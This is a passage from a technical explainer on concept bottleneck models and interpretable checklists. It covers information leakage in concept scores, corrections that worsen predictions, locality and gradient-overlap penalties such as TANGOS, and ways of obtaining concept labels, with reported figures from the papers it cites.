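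When the extractor and the head are trained separately, the extractor learns only from concept labels and the head learns from true concepts, so encoding the outcome in the concept scores doesn't reduce the extractor's training loss. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes the advice to train them separately to Margeloiu and colleagues. ProbChecklist can't be trained this way because it has no concept labels.

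### Predicting concepts in order

Havasi and colleagues also addressed the overly simple concept predictor. Most extractors score each concept separately, so the head gets no indication that, for example, two x-ray concepts that depend on the same faint shadow are always true or false together.

An autoregressive model predicts the concepts one after another, and each prediction can depend on the earlier answers:

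p(c₁, …, c_M | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_M | x, c₁, …, c_(M−1)).

The model gives the first x-ray concept a probability of 0.5. The second concept has a probability of 1 if the first is yes and 0 if it is no. A checklist that requires both then gets the correct probability of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Correcting the first concept also changes the second. The model can express these dependencies with hard answers, so it relies less on information hidden in the scores.

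Kalampalikis and colleagues compared such a model with an ordinary one. On the clothing pictures, its accuracy was 52.3%, below the 60% limit, so there was no sign of leakage. On bird photographs, it predicted more concepts correctly than the ordinary model (94.2% against 80.9%) but fewer species (67.0% against 73.8%), and training took 14 times as long. If a checklist used such a model, the short recursion that computes the probability of at least T ticks would no longer work, because each concept's probability would depend on which earlier concepts are true, not just on how many.

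### Pulling scores to fixed values

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training objective inherently allows leakage. It requires each concept to be recoverable from its score, but it doesn't prevent the score from containing other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole input and still satisfy the objective.

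Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds the missing requirement. It comes from the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep what is relevant to one thing and discard the rest. Formally, the penalty is on I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that the representation Z_j of concept j holds about the input X beyond the concept itself. For yes-or-no concepts, training then amounts to minimising

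task loss + β · (concept loss) + γ · Σ (a_j − t_j)²,

where a_j is the unbounded score before the sigmoid, and the target t_j is 3 if concept j is true and −3 if it is false. In the readmission example, scores of 0.71 and 0.99 correspond to unbounded scores of 0.9 and 4.6. The penalty pulls both to 3, where the head can't tell them apart. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs any small differences that remain.

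BotCL's penalty on undecided scores looks similar, but it pushes a score towards the nearer end. The minimal model's penalty uses a target that depends on the concept label, so it also corrects wrong answers but can't be computed without labels.

Almudévar and colleagues left some known facts off the concept list and measured how much of the uncertainty about them the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. The table shows the results for images of objects on a robot arm, where the task is to name the object's shape, and for bird species:

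| Model | Robot arm: uncertainty removed | Robot arm: task accuracy | Birds: uncertainty removed | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Autoregressive, hard concepts | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
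| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The robot-arm concepts reveal little about the object's shape, so a model that used only those concepts would get about a quarter of the shapes right. The ordinary model got nearly all of them right, so its predictions barely depended on the listed concepts. Its scores also contained information irrelevant to the task, such as the object's vertical position. The autoregressive model's internal scores held as much extra information as the ordinary model's, but its head couldn't use that information because it received only hard yes-or-no answers.

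The measure misses some leakage. On a similar set of generated shapes, the minimal model with low γ removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the hidden facts, the colours of the floor and walls. But it classified every shape correctly, while the hard-concept models classified about 30% correctly. Its scores must have contained information about the shape, which the measure did not track.

Hidden information is harder to remove from concept scores for real photographs. On birds, the differences in uncertainty removed were within the margin of error. On a set of ten everyday classes, the strongest penalty reduced the share of uncertainty removed only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for varied images. The penalty had little effect on concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% for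 bird attributes at the highest setting.

Corrections also become simpler, because a user's "yes" has the definite value 3. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase the error in an ordinary model, whose unbounded scores give "yes" no definite value. Their model with low or medium γ gained the most from corrections. On a set of animal photographs where no model leaked much, all the methods benefited about equally.

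### Restricting what each concept can influence

Kalampalikis and colleagues limit leakage by restricting the connections between concepts and classes. In an ordinary bottleneck, every concept score can affect every class. The score for "shoes" should be near zero for any top, but the head could still use small variations in it to distinguish shirts from pullovers. With their system, CREAM, developers specify which concepts may affect which classes and each other, and the system removes all other connections. "T-shirt", for example, depends only on "tops".

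The researchers tested these restrictions separately on the clothing pictures. The first row is the ordinary model from their main comparison:

| Restrictions | Task accuracy | Points above the 60% limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 31.2 |
| Links between concepts | 90.3% | 30.3 |
| Links between concepts, with mutually exclusive groups | 67.6% | 7.6 |
| Links from concepts to classes | 57.3% | 0 |
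| All of these | 57.1% | 0 |

Restricting the links from concepts to classes was enough to bring accuracy below the limit. Leakage is still possible, because a model could encode three classes that all depend on "tops" as three levels of that one score. The accuracy suggests that the trained models did not do this.

Every item in a checklist counts towards its single answer, so there are no links between items and the answer to remove. ProbChecklist instead limits the links between inputs and extractors by giving each extractor only one input.

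### Side channels

Without leakage, CREAM misclassified more than 40% of the clothing pictures. The eight concepts are an incomplete concept set, meaning they leave out information the head needs to classify the pictures accurately. Some developers therefore add a side channel, a set of unnamed values that go from the input to the head alongside the concepts. A side channel raised CREAM's accuracy to 92.4%, close to the 92.7% of an ordinary network.

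A side channel keeps the extra information in a known place instead of mixing it into the score for "chronic pain". But the head may rely on the side channel and ignore the concepts, in which case correcting a concept doesn't change the prediction. Kalampalikis and colleagues therefore switch off the whole side channel at random during training, so that the head has to learn to predict without it. They also estimate what share of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts and recommend at least half, which still allows up to half to come from values that nobody can check. In a checklist, a side channel would be an item that a nurse couldn't confirm or correct.

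### The case for harmless leakage

Until 2026, most researchers in the field treated leakage as a defect to eliminate. In June of that year, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that they should instead control it so that it does no harm. Concept sets in practice are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. A model without leakage can therefore use only part of the available evidence, and users won't accept the loss of accuracy.

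He calls leakage benign if each concept's representation divides into a part that changes when someone corrects the concept and a remainder, R, that meets two conditions with them:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainder holds everything in the input that helps predict the label and is missing from the concepts.
- Localisation: what a concept contributes to the prediction is in the part that a correction changes, and not spread over the rest.

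To encourage this, he adds the intervention loss, which is the task loss after replacing all the concepts with their true values. The head must then learn to combine correct concepts with the remainder. He suggests that localisation follows because training tends to find simple solutions, and using the corrected value is simpler than storing the same fact elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this hypothesis, an ordinary network trained with the intervention loss, but without any loss for predicting concepts, still learned to respond sensibly to corrections.

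His main example uses the 200 bird species with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts:

| | Separately trained, little leakage | 500 unnamed values added, with intervention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Area under the ROC curve for concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The second model also gained more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, compared with 4.5 for two runs of the model with little leakage. Without the intervention loss, the overlap was only 2.0. He concludes that the leaky model uses its concepts in much the same way as the other model, and that critics have not specified a measure by which it is less interpretable.

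The overlap is weaker evidence than it appears, since hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The leaky model gets about 26 more species right per hundred photographs, and a reader can't work out why from the 22 concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a label is conditionally interpretable if the rest of the input adds nothing once the concepts are known. The leaky model fails this test by design, although the paper treats interpretability as a matter of degree.

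For some uses, a partial explanation with 73% accuracy may be better than a full one with 48%. A partial explanation won't work for a printed checklist, because a person has to be able to compute the answer from the items alone.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the two conditions do not guarantee safe corrections, and proves how badly the head can respond to them. The June paper by Espinosa Zarlenga, who is also a co-author here, had already noted that the conditions describe the representation and can't ensure that the head responds well to corrections.

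The paper defines intervention harm as the average task loss after correcting a set of concepts, minus the average loss before. The proof constructs a model with large harm. To illustrate, suppose a risk score adds 1 point for chronic pain and 10 for living alone. The concept list includes pain but not living alone, and a side channel records only whether the extractor's yes-or-no answer about pain matches the true answer about living alone. The head can combine these two inputs to recover whether the patient lives alone.

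Now take a patient who has chronic pain and lives with family, so the correct score is 1. The extractor misses the pain:

| | Pain | Side channel | Lives alone, according to the head | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | no | same | no | 0 |
| After correction | yes | same | yes | 11 |

The doctor's correction is right, but it moves the prediction from 1 point too low to 10 points too high. This happens because the side channel still carries the value "same", which was true only of the extractor's answer.

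If the extractor is wrong about pain for a share p of patients, and living alone adds b points, the correction raises the average squared error from p to b²p. With p at 1% and b at 10, the error rises from 0.01 to 1. Localisation holds exactly in this model. Sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits when p is 1%, and the shortfall shrinks towards zero as p does, but a large enough b can still make the harm arbitrarily large. The theorem doesn't cover perfect sufficiency, which in this construction would require an extractor that never makes mistakes and so never needs correcting.

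The construction is artificial, and the intervention loss would penalise it heavily. But that loss covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept. A doctor with 50 concepts to review might correct two or three. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

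In each training step, the software samples several sets of already corrected concepts and one more concept to correct. The loss on these samples adjusts the head and the side channel but not the concept predictions, because the extractor could otherwise reduce the loss by distorting the concepts.

The researchers tested both losses on bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders:

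| Training | Change in loss after all corrections | Largest increase along the way | Orders with a harmful step | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added loss | +0.0198 | – | – | 77.9% |
| Intervention loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| Intervention and monotonic loss | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

With the intervention loss alone, correcting every concept helped slightly, but in nine out of ten correction orders the model was at some point worse than with no corrections. The monotonic loss reduced the harm to almost nothing, though some still occurred in about half of the orders. The harm was greater when the concept set left out more of what the task needs. In a separate experiment on artificial data, 84% of correction orders were harmful without either loss.

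The percentages make the problem look larger than the losses do, because they include every increase, however small. But all these figures are averages over many images, and a correction that is safe on average can still turn a right answer into a wrong one for a particular patient.

Correcting an item can make the answer wrong even in a plain checklist without leakage. Suppose the threshold T is 2 and the true answers to three items are yes, yes and no, but the extractor outputs yes, no and yes. The two errors cancel, so the count is still 2 and the answer is right. If a nurse corrects only the third item, the count falls to 1 and the answer is wrong until someone corrects the second item too. The monotonic loss would not help, because it adjusts the head's weights and the side channel, and a checklist has neither.

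## Limiting which parts of the input a concept uses

A concept score can match its label in every test image and still come from the wrong part of the input. Suppose an extractor learns to predict "black tail" from bird photographs in which nearly every species with a black tail also has a black head. The extractor can then score the tail from the head. A person comparing its predictions with the photographs will find few errors until the model has to classify a bird whose head and tail differ in color.

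### Concepts that respond to the wrong region

Sinha and Zhang report that Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found that heat maps for concepts in bottleneck models also highlighted irrelevant background. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured this problem by changing the images. They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that fully determines it. A model respects locality if changes outside this region do not change the concept score.

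Their simplest images have one, two, four or eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square, and the concepts record which shape is where. The shapes are independent, so a triangle on the left gives no hint about the shape on the right. For each concept, a search procedure looked for the change outside the local region that moved the score most. The researchers averaged these worst-case changes over the M concepts:

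(1/M) · Σ_j max |p_j(x′) − p_j(x)|,

where x′ is any image that agrees with x inside the local region of concept j. They trained networks with three to seven layers, all of which predicted every concept correctly. The average worst-case change was at least 0.4 for every network, and above 0.9 for those with seven layers. It remained at 1.0 for seven-layer networks even when the researchers held the number of weights constant, so the cause seems to be depth and not size.

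This is a harsh test, because the search can use pixel values that no camera would produce. A milder test is to black out part of the image. An ideal model's score would change a lot when the mask covers the concept's own region, and not at all when it covers the region of an unrelated concept:

| Images | Model | Change, own region covered | Change, other region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
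| Birds | Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes | Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the artificial shapes, the seven-layer network passed this test fairly well, although its worst-case change was 1.0. On birds, the ordinary model failed. Covering the tail affected the tail concepts barely more than covering another part did, and in one example the model predicted the same tail colour even with the tail hidden. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model infers the colour from the head or body. The smaller numbers for the concept embedding model do not show an improvement, because its scores barely changed even when the mask covered the relevant region.

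This can happen without any loss of accuracy when concepts are correlated. If two concepts agree in 95% of images, a network that detects only the first is still right about the second in 95% of images. The researchers measured the largest difference in score between images with the same true value for a concept. More varied training data reduced this difference, which fell to 0.06 for shapes and 0.14 for birds and scenes when the data included half of the available concept combinations. Changes to the training procedure helped less. Neither a penalty on large weights nor training on deliberately altered images brought the largest difference below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

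### Extractors that receive only part of the input

The surest way to stop an extractor from using the wrong input is to withhold that input. Makhija and colleagues call an extractor restricted this way "focused". It may be an LSTM that receives one vital sign, an image network that receives one region of the image, or a decision tree that uses only some of the variables. The restriction holds for every patient, so nobody has to inspect a heat map to confirm it.

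With this limit, no concept can compare two inputs. A heart rate above the systolic (upper) blood pressure is a warning sign of shock, but an extractor that receives only one of the two can't detect it. A checklist can approximate the comparison with several concepts. For each of the levels 80, 90, 100 and 110, one concept records whether the heart rate is above the level, and another whether the blood pressure is at or below it. With T = 5, the answer is yes exactly when the heart rate is above at least one level that the blood pressure is not above. A heart rate of 105 and a pressure of 95 give three ticks and two ticks, so the answer is yes. If the values are swapped, they give two ticks and one, so the answer is no. But this comparison takes eight items, and a doctor would have to work out what they mean together.

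In images, a fixed region is useful only if the concept always appears in the same place, which may be true of carefully aligned x-rays but not of bird photographs. An extractor can instead score every position and pass on only the highest score, so that a single small region decides the answer, but it may choose the wrong region. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested models of this kind on the usual bird photographs and compared each concept's highest-scoring position with the annotated position of the body part. When all images of a species had the same concept labels, the models predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. The highest-scoring position was near the correct part 4.4 times as often for head concepts as for body concepts.

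The labels explain this result. If every photograph of a species has the same list of attributes, an extractor only needs to recognise the species, and the animal's head is the best part of the image for that. The restriction forced each concept to use local evidence, but which evidence worked best depended on the labels.

Focusing also doesn't determine what an extractor computes from the part of the input it receives. The count of possible tick patterns showed that, even with one extractor per digit, a great many meaningless sets of concepts can predict every label correctly.

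### Penalising broad and overlapping gradients

A softer approach gives each extractor all or much of the input and penalises extractors that use too much of it. *TANGOS* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a penalty to improve predictions from tables of data. Makhija and colleagues adopted it to make ProbChecklist's concepts easier to read.

The penalty uses gradient attributions. For concept i and input value j, the attribution is the slope

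a_ij = ∂p_i / ∂x_j.

If x_j rises by a small amount ε, the score of concept i changes by about ε · a_ij. In an image, each concept has one attribution per pixel. These form a vector a_i, which software can display as a heat map. Jeffares and colleagues apply the same definition to the units in a network's hidden layer, which need not be concepts.

The first term of the penalty encourages each concept to specialise:

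L_spec = average over examples and concepts of Σ_j |a_ij|.

The sum of absolute values is known as the L1 norm. As with the sparse autoencoder's penalty on its concept values, it favours a few large entries over many moderate ones. The second term discourages two concepts from using the input in the same way:

L_orth = average over examples and pairs of concepts of |a_i · a_k| / (‖a_i‖ ‖a_k‖).

Here a_i · a_k is the dot product and ‖a_i‖ is the length of the vector, so the fraction is the absolute value of the cosine similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. The total penalty is λ₁ · L_spec + λ₂ · L_orth. For layers with many units, Jeffares and colleagues compare only 50 random pairs to save time, but four concepts per image form only six pairs, so comparing them all is fast.

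Take an image with only two pixels and two concepts:

| Attributions of concept 1 | Attributions of concept 2 | L_spec | L_orth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.4 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.4 | 1 |

In the first row, both concepts depend on both pixels in nearly the same way. With both weights set to 1, the penalty is 2.36. Giving each concept its own pixel, as in the second row, lowers the penalty to 1.

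The third row shows why the second term isn't enough. Both concepts again use both pixels, but the products 0.48 and −0.48 cancel, so the attributions are perpendicular and L_orth is 0 even though they overlap. Only L_spec distinguishes this case from the second row.

The two concepts in the last row are opposites, so one is redundant, and the formula correctly gives them the highest possible similarity, 1. Makhija and colleagues print the formula without the absolute value, which would change this similarity to −1. If their program follows the printed version, training rewards an extractor for learning a concept and its opposite.

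L_spec can also fall without any specialisation. Attributions of (0.1, 0.1) are spread evenly over both pixels, but they sum to only 0.2, compared with 1.0 for a concept that uses a single pixel. This matters for a checklist because each score comes from a sigmoid, which flattens near 0 and 1, so an extractor can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident while still using the same pixels.

TANGOS worked well for its original purpose. Jeffares and colleagues compared it with six common regularisers and with no regulariser on 20 tabular datasets, and it gave the lowest error on ten. In a temperature forecasting task, TANGOS made the units' attributions less alike, while a penalty on large weights and dropout, which switches off random units during training, each made them more alike. Using both TANGOS terms gave a lower error than using either alone on five of six datasets. The researchers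 suspect that the first term alone lets units use the same inputs, and that the second alone makes them use separate but irrelevant ones. Their comparison measured prediction error, not which inputs the units used, so it doesn't test this explanation directly.

They also applied the penalty to a network for handwritten digits with ten units in its last hidden layer. The units' heat maps overlapped heavily without the penalty and hardly at all with it. One unit seemed to respond to whether the digit had a closed loop at the lower left. Positive outputs from this unit pushed the prediction towards 0, 2, 6 and 8, and negative outputs pushed it towards 3, 5 and 9. This interpretation is plausible, but it is based on twelve images, and nobody tested it by opening or closing the loop in an image.

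### The cost of readable concepts

Makhija and colleagues tried several strengths of the penalty on the four-digit test, where a model that always answers no is right 79.56% of the time:

| Concepts per image | Weight on sparsity (λ₁) | Weight on similarity (λ₂) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 95.5% | 0.829 | 0.981 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 93.4% | 0.761 | 0.988 |
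| 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 92.9% | 0.745 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 79.3% | 0.485 | 0.978 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 97.2% | 0.933 | 0.930 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 97.0% | 0.901 | 0.961 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1 | 97.0% | 0.904 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 78.9% | 0.491 | 0.844 |

Without the penalty, the heat maps of the two concepts for an image nearly coincided, so the second concept largely repeated the first. With the strongest penalty, the heat maps separated. For the second image, whose rule is that the digit must be odd, one concept responded to the upper half and seemed to represent "a horizontal or slightly curved stroke". The other responded to the centre and seemed to represent "a vertical stroke". Both were true for the examples of 5, 7 and 9. Only the first was true for an 8, only the second for a 4, and neither for a 0 or a 2.

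These descriptions are an improvement over two copies of an unnamed score because a person can check them against a picture. But the seven example images didn't include a 1 or a 3, which are also odd numbers. A handwritten 1 often has no horizontal stroke, and a 3 has no vertical one, so if the descriptions were accurate, many of these digits would not be marked as having both concepts.

With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell slightly below that of always answering no. With two concepts per image, the model still found about 500 of the 511 positive cases in the test set, but false alarms rose from about 100 to 530. With four concepts per image, it found about 430 positive cases and raised nearly 450 false alarms, compared with 475 positive cases and 34 false alarms without the penalty.

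Such false alarms may arise because a checklist only adds up ticks. "Odd" corresponds to both strokes together, but the checklist can't require that two ticks come from the same image. Suppose the concepts for the other images behave similarly, and T is 5, the value that Makhija and colleagues used for eight concepts in their main experiments. Two satisfied rules give four ticks. A single stray tick, like the one for the vertical stroke in a 4, then raises the count to five and produces a wrong yes. Simple strokes are therefore worse checklist items than "odd digit", though they may be easier to name.

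The weaker penalties reduced accuracy only slightly, by about 0.2 percentage points with four concepts per image and by two to three points with two. Part of the two-concept drop could be chance, since the unpenalised model averaged 92.8% in the main experiments. Accuracy fell much further when the sparsity weight rose to 10, which supports the researchers' remark that accuracy is more sensitive to this weight than to the other. However, they describe recognisable strokes only for the strongest penalty, so the table doesn't show whether a weaker one would give concepts that are both readable and accurate.

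The choice of weights also depends on the data. For the heart-rate and white-cell concepts, Makhija and colleagues used a sparsity weight of only 0.1 and a similarity weight of 10. Without the penalty, the heat maps for their two concepts of diastolic (lower) blood pressure were identical.

### Filters that respond in one place

TANGOS limits the number of pixels a concept uses, but those pixels can be scattered over the image. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, designed a loss that trains each filter in an image network to respond in a single compact location. A filter scans the image for a pattern and outputs a map of where it responded. In an ordinary network, one filter may respond to both a cat's head and its legs.

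The loss compares each n by n map with n² + 1 templates. One template is for images in which the filter should stay silent, and its values are all −1. Each of the others describes a response centred on one position, with the value

max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

at a distance of d steps from the centre, counted horizontally and vertically. All the values are then multiplied by a small constant. In an 8 by 8 map, the values are 1 at the centre, 0.5 one step away, 0 at two steps, −0.5 at three and −1 from four steps onwards. The fit between a map and a template is the sum of the products of their values. A single response of 2 at the centre gives a fit of 2. A second response of 2 at the opposite end of the image lowers the fit to 0, so training suppresses it. As *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) explains, the negative values are what leave the filter with at most one significant peak.

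The filter loss is −I(X; T), the negative mutual information between the filter's maps X and the templates T. Apart from a constant, it is the sum of the uncertainty about whether the map belongs to the filter's own category of image and the uncertainty about where in the image the part is. The method requires no part labels. The software assigns each filter to the category that activates it most.

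The researchers measured how often a filter's active region overlapped its best-matching body part. Averaged over six kinds of animal, this share rose from 0.495 to 0.770 for one standard network and also rose for the other three. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points when a network had to distinguish one kind of animal from everything else. It rose by 0.5 to 8.0 points when the network had to choose among several kinds, perhaps because clear filters made the later stages of training easier.

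The filters usually represented heads. The loss requires each filter to respond in one place but allows different filters to respond in the same place, so a checklist built from them might count the same head several times. The loss also excludes concepts that have no single location, such as "striped" or "swelling on both sides".

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the filter loss can push every filter towards copying the diagnosis, a weakness it shares with BotCL's contrastive loss. However, each filter would still respond in only one place.

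### Excerpts that identify their concept

In text, a concept can be limited to a short passage, just as an image concept can be limited to a small region. For each concept, the model in *EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) selects an excerpt of three to ten consecutive words and uses only that excerpt to determine whether the concept is present. A linear head then predicts the text's category from these yes-or-no results.

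To keep the concepts apart, a second classifier receives each excerpt that led to a yes and has to work out which concept it belongs to. The concepts need no labels, since the correct answer is just the concept's number. The training objective is

prediction loss − λ · Σ_i c_i · log q(i | excerpt i),

where c_i is 1 if concept i is present and q is the probability that the classifier gives to the right concept. With ten concepts, a classifier that guesses evenly gives a loss of 2.3 for each concept present, and one that assigns 0.9 to the right concept gives 0.1. The loss is therefore low when all the excerpts for one concept resemble each other and differ from the excerpts for the rest.

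Bouchacourt and Denoyer tested the method with ten concepts on encyclopedia entries and news articles. After training, they fitted a new classifier to the excerpts to measure how recognisable the concepts were:

| Model | Entries: category | Entries: concept recognised | News: category | News: concept recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDUCE | 97.0% | 82.4% | 87.5% | 78% |
| Without the concept loss | 97.4% | 25.9% | 88.2% | 31.0% |
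| With a sparsity penalty instead | 96.5% | 44% | 86.3% | 56% |
| Ordinary network, full text | 98.8% | – | 92.1% | – |

The concept loss made excerpts far more recognisable and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On news, most of the accuracy gap with the ordinary network came from restricting the classifier to ten yes-or-no concepts. Penalising the number of concepts present was worse on both measures, so having few active concepts did not make them distinct enough.

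A concept that a classifier can recognise may still be unclear to a person. The excerpts selected for one news concept included "his ever-growing swimming" and "launch of a video display chip", and the researchers could not define the concept clearly. The results for beer reviews are more convincing because people had marked which sentences discussed which aspect, and the model had not used these marks in training. For one concept, 97% of the selected words were about the beer's appearance, and for another, 92% were about its smell. A third was split, with 56% about smell and 41% about taste.

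Makhija and colleagues describe ProbChecklist's text concepts using lists of words from a whole set of abstracts. A clinician could check an excerpt much faster than such a list. But an excerpt can mislead if it leaves out context. For example, the model could select "evidence of a tumour" from "no evidence of a tumour". The model also uses the entire text to choose the excerpt, so information from elsewhere can still affect the answer. If it selected "the government said" only in articles about business, the phrase would indicate a topic that has little to do with governments.

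### What a heat map can establish about meaning

Concepts can satisfy both terms of TANGOS while using the wrong parts of the input. For example, a concept that a developer calls "tail colour" might depend only on a few pixels of the head, while "head shape" depends only on a few pixels of the tail. The attributions are sparse and separate, so swapping the two regions would leave the penalty unchanged. Training needs some information about where each concept belongs in order to favour the right region.

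*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) starts from concepts whose names indicate where to look in the image. The language model GPT-4o writes these concepts, and each combines a body part with an attribute, such as "black beak". The network averages its features over the whole image before it predicts the concepts, so any position can influence any concept. The method therefore adds training that ties each prediction to the region relevant to that concept. A model like ProbChecklist can't use this approach directly, because its concepts have no names until someone interprets them after training.

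A penalty on overlap can also discourage correct concepts. A wing's colour and its pattern occupy the same pixels, and a radiologist may look for two different signs along the same edge of a joint. In a time series, the average heart rate over four hours has attributions of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and the latest heart rate has (0, 0, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, so the penalty discourages this pair, although a doctor would understand both concepts and have good reason to want them. BotCL's distinctiveness loss is less strict here because it compares the features that concepts respond to, not the pixels they use.

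Even for a single concept, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose an extractor scores each side of a knee for a bone spur and outputs the higher score, with 0.9 on the left and 0.8 on the right. A gradient heat map highlights only the left side, because a slight change on the right does not affect the output. A reader would wrongly conclude that the extractor does not use the right side. But covering the left side lowers the output only to 0.8, because the extractor then outputs the right side's score.

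Heat maps are even weaker evidence when they are part of the training objective. TANGOS measures gradients only at the training examples, so a score can be almost flat at each one but change sharply a short distance away. The maps would then look tidy even if the extractor used as much of the image as before. A more independent check is to cover the regions that a map leaves blank, as Raman and colleagues did with regions that should be irrelevant, because the penalty doesn't train the extractor to pass this check.

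## Tying concepts to labels, words and expert judgement

Penalties on gradients and overlap can make concepts compact and distinct, but they contain no information about what "tail colour" means. That information has to come from people, either directly or through text they have written. Providing it takes the most work when an expert labels every example for every concept, and the least when someone writes a list of words and an existing AI model scores each image against it.

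### Labels for every example

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), by Margeloiu and colleagues, formally sets out three ways a concept bottleneck model can use concept labels. Let x be the input, g the extractor, f the head, c the labelled concepts and y the task label.

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict y from the true concepts c.
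- Sequential training fits g in the same way, but then fits f to predict y from the extractor's output g(x).
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising task loss + λ · (concept loss).

Koh and colleagues compared the three on their knee x-rays and bird photographs:

| Training | Knees: typical error in grade | Birds: species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
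| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

Joint training approaches ordinary training as λ shrinks to 0, and sequential training as λ grows. It has an advantage on birds, but it also encourages the extractor to encode extra information in its scores. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which joint training gives more accurate predictions and sequential training gives more robust concepts.

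Independent training suits a checklist because developers can choose the items and T from the labelled concepts with an integer program, and the extractor can't influence the result. But the head then learns from true concept values and receives estimates in use, as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes. Suppose T is 3 and the extractor detects each true concept 80% of the time. Only 51% of patients with exactly three true concepts would get all three ticks. Sequential training, which chooses T from the extractor's output, might lower T to 2. The checklist would then flag 90% of these patients, but it would also raise more false alarms among the rest.

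Concept labels give each concept an agreed meaning, so developers can count the extractor's errors. They don't determine which part of the image the extractor uses or, as the parity experiment showed, how a learned head combines the concepts.

### Missing and disputed labels

Labelling 10,000 x-rays for ten concepts takes 100,000 judgements. To save effort, annotators can label only some of the images for each concept, and training can skip the gaps. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* uses the loss

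(1/|Ω|) · Σ_((i,k) ∈ Ω) BCE(p_ik, c_ik),

where Ω is the set of image–concept pairs that have a label, p_ik is the score of concept k for image i, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy. Filling the gaps with "no" instead would train the extractor to deny concepts that nobody had looked for.

That method labels about 1,000 images per concept. It chooses half of them from images that activate the concept in the original network, because a random sample might contain very few examples of a rare concept. It also gives extra weight to the rarer answer. The resulting scores will tend to be too high for rare concepts if read as probabilities, so developers should choose τ on a sample with the usual mix of cases.

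Labels can also be wrong or disputed. Each attribute label in the bird collection came from a single crowd worker without expert training, who might have had to decide between a "red belly" and a "rufous belly". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. The vote removes many random mistakes, but it gives every photograph of a species the same labels, even if the bird's tail is hidden. Models trained on such labels predicted wing and tail concepts mostly from the head.

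A language model that accepts images does not easily solve the labelling problem. When GPT-4.1 labelled the bird photographs one at a time, it agreed with the crowd workers on 74.0% of the answers. With 25 photographs in a grid, which cuts the number of calls by a factor of 25, agreement was 69.5%, and without example images of the concept it was 65.9%. These figures do not measure how many of the disagreements were the crowd workers' mistakes.

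### Judging definitions instead of patients

*Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) asks people to judge whether, for example, a prescription for lorazepam is a sign of anxiety, because this takes far less time than reading a patient's chart to decide whether "anxiety" applies. In the paper's model, a concept is true if the record contains at least one code from the concept's list, so each concept is itself a checklist with T = 1.

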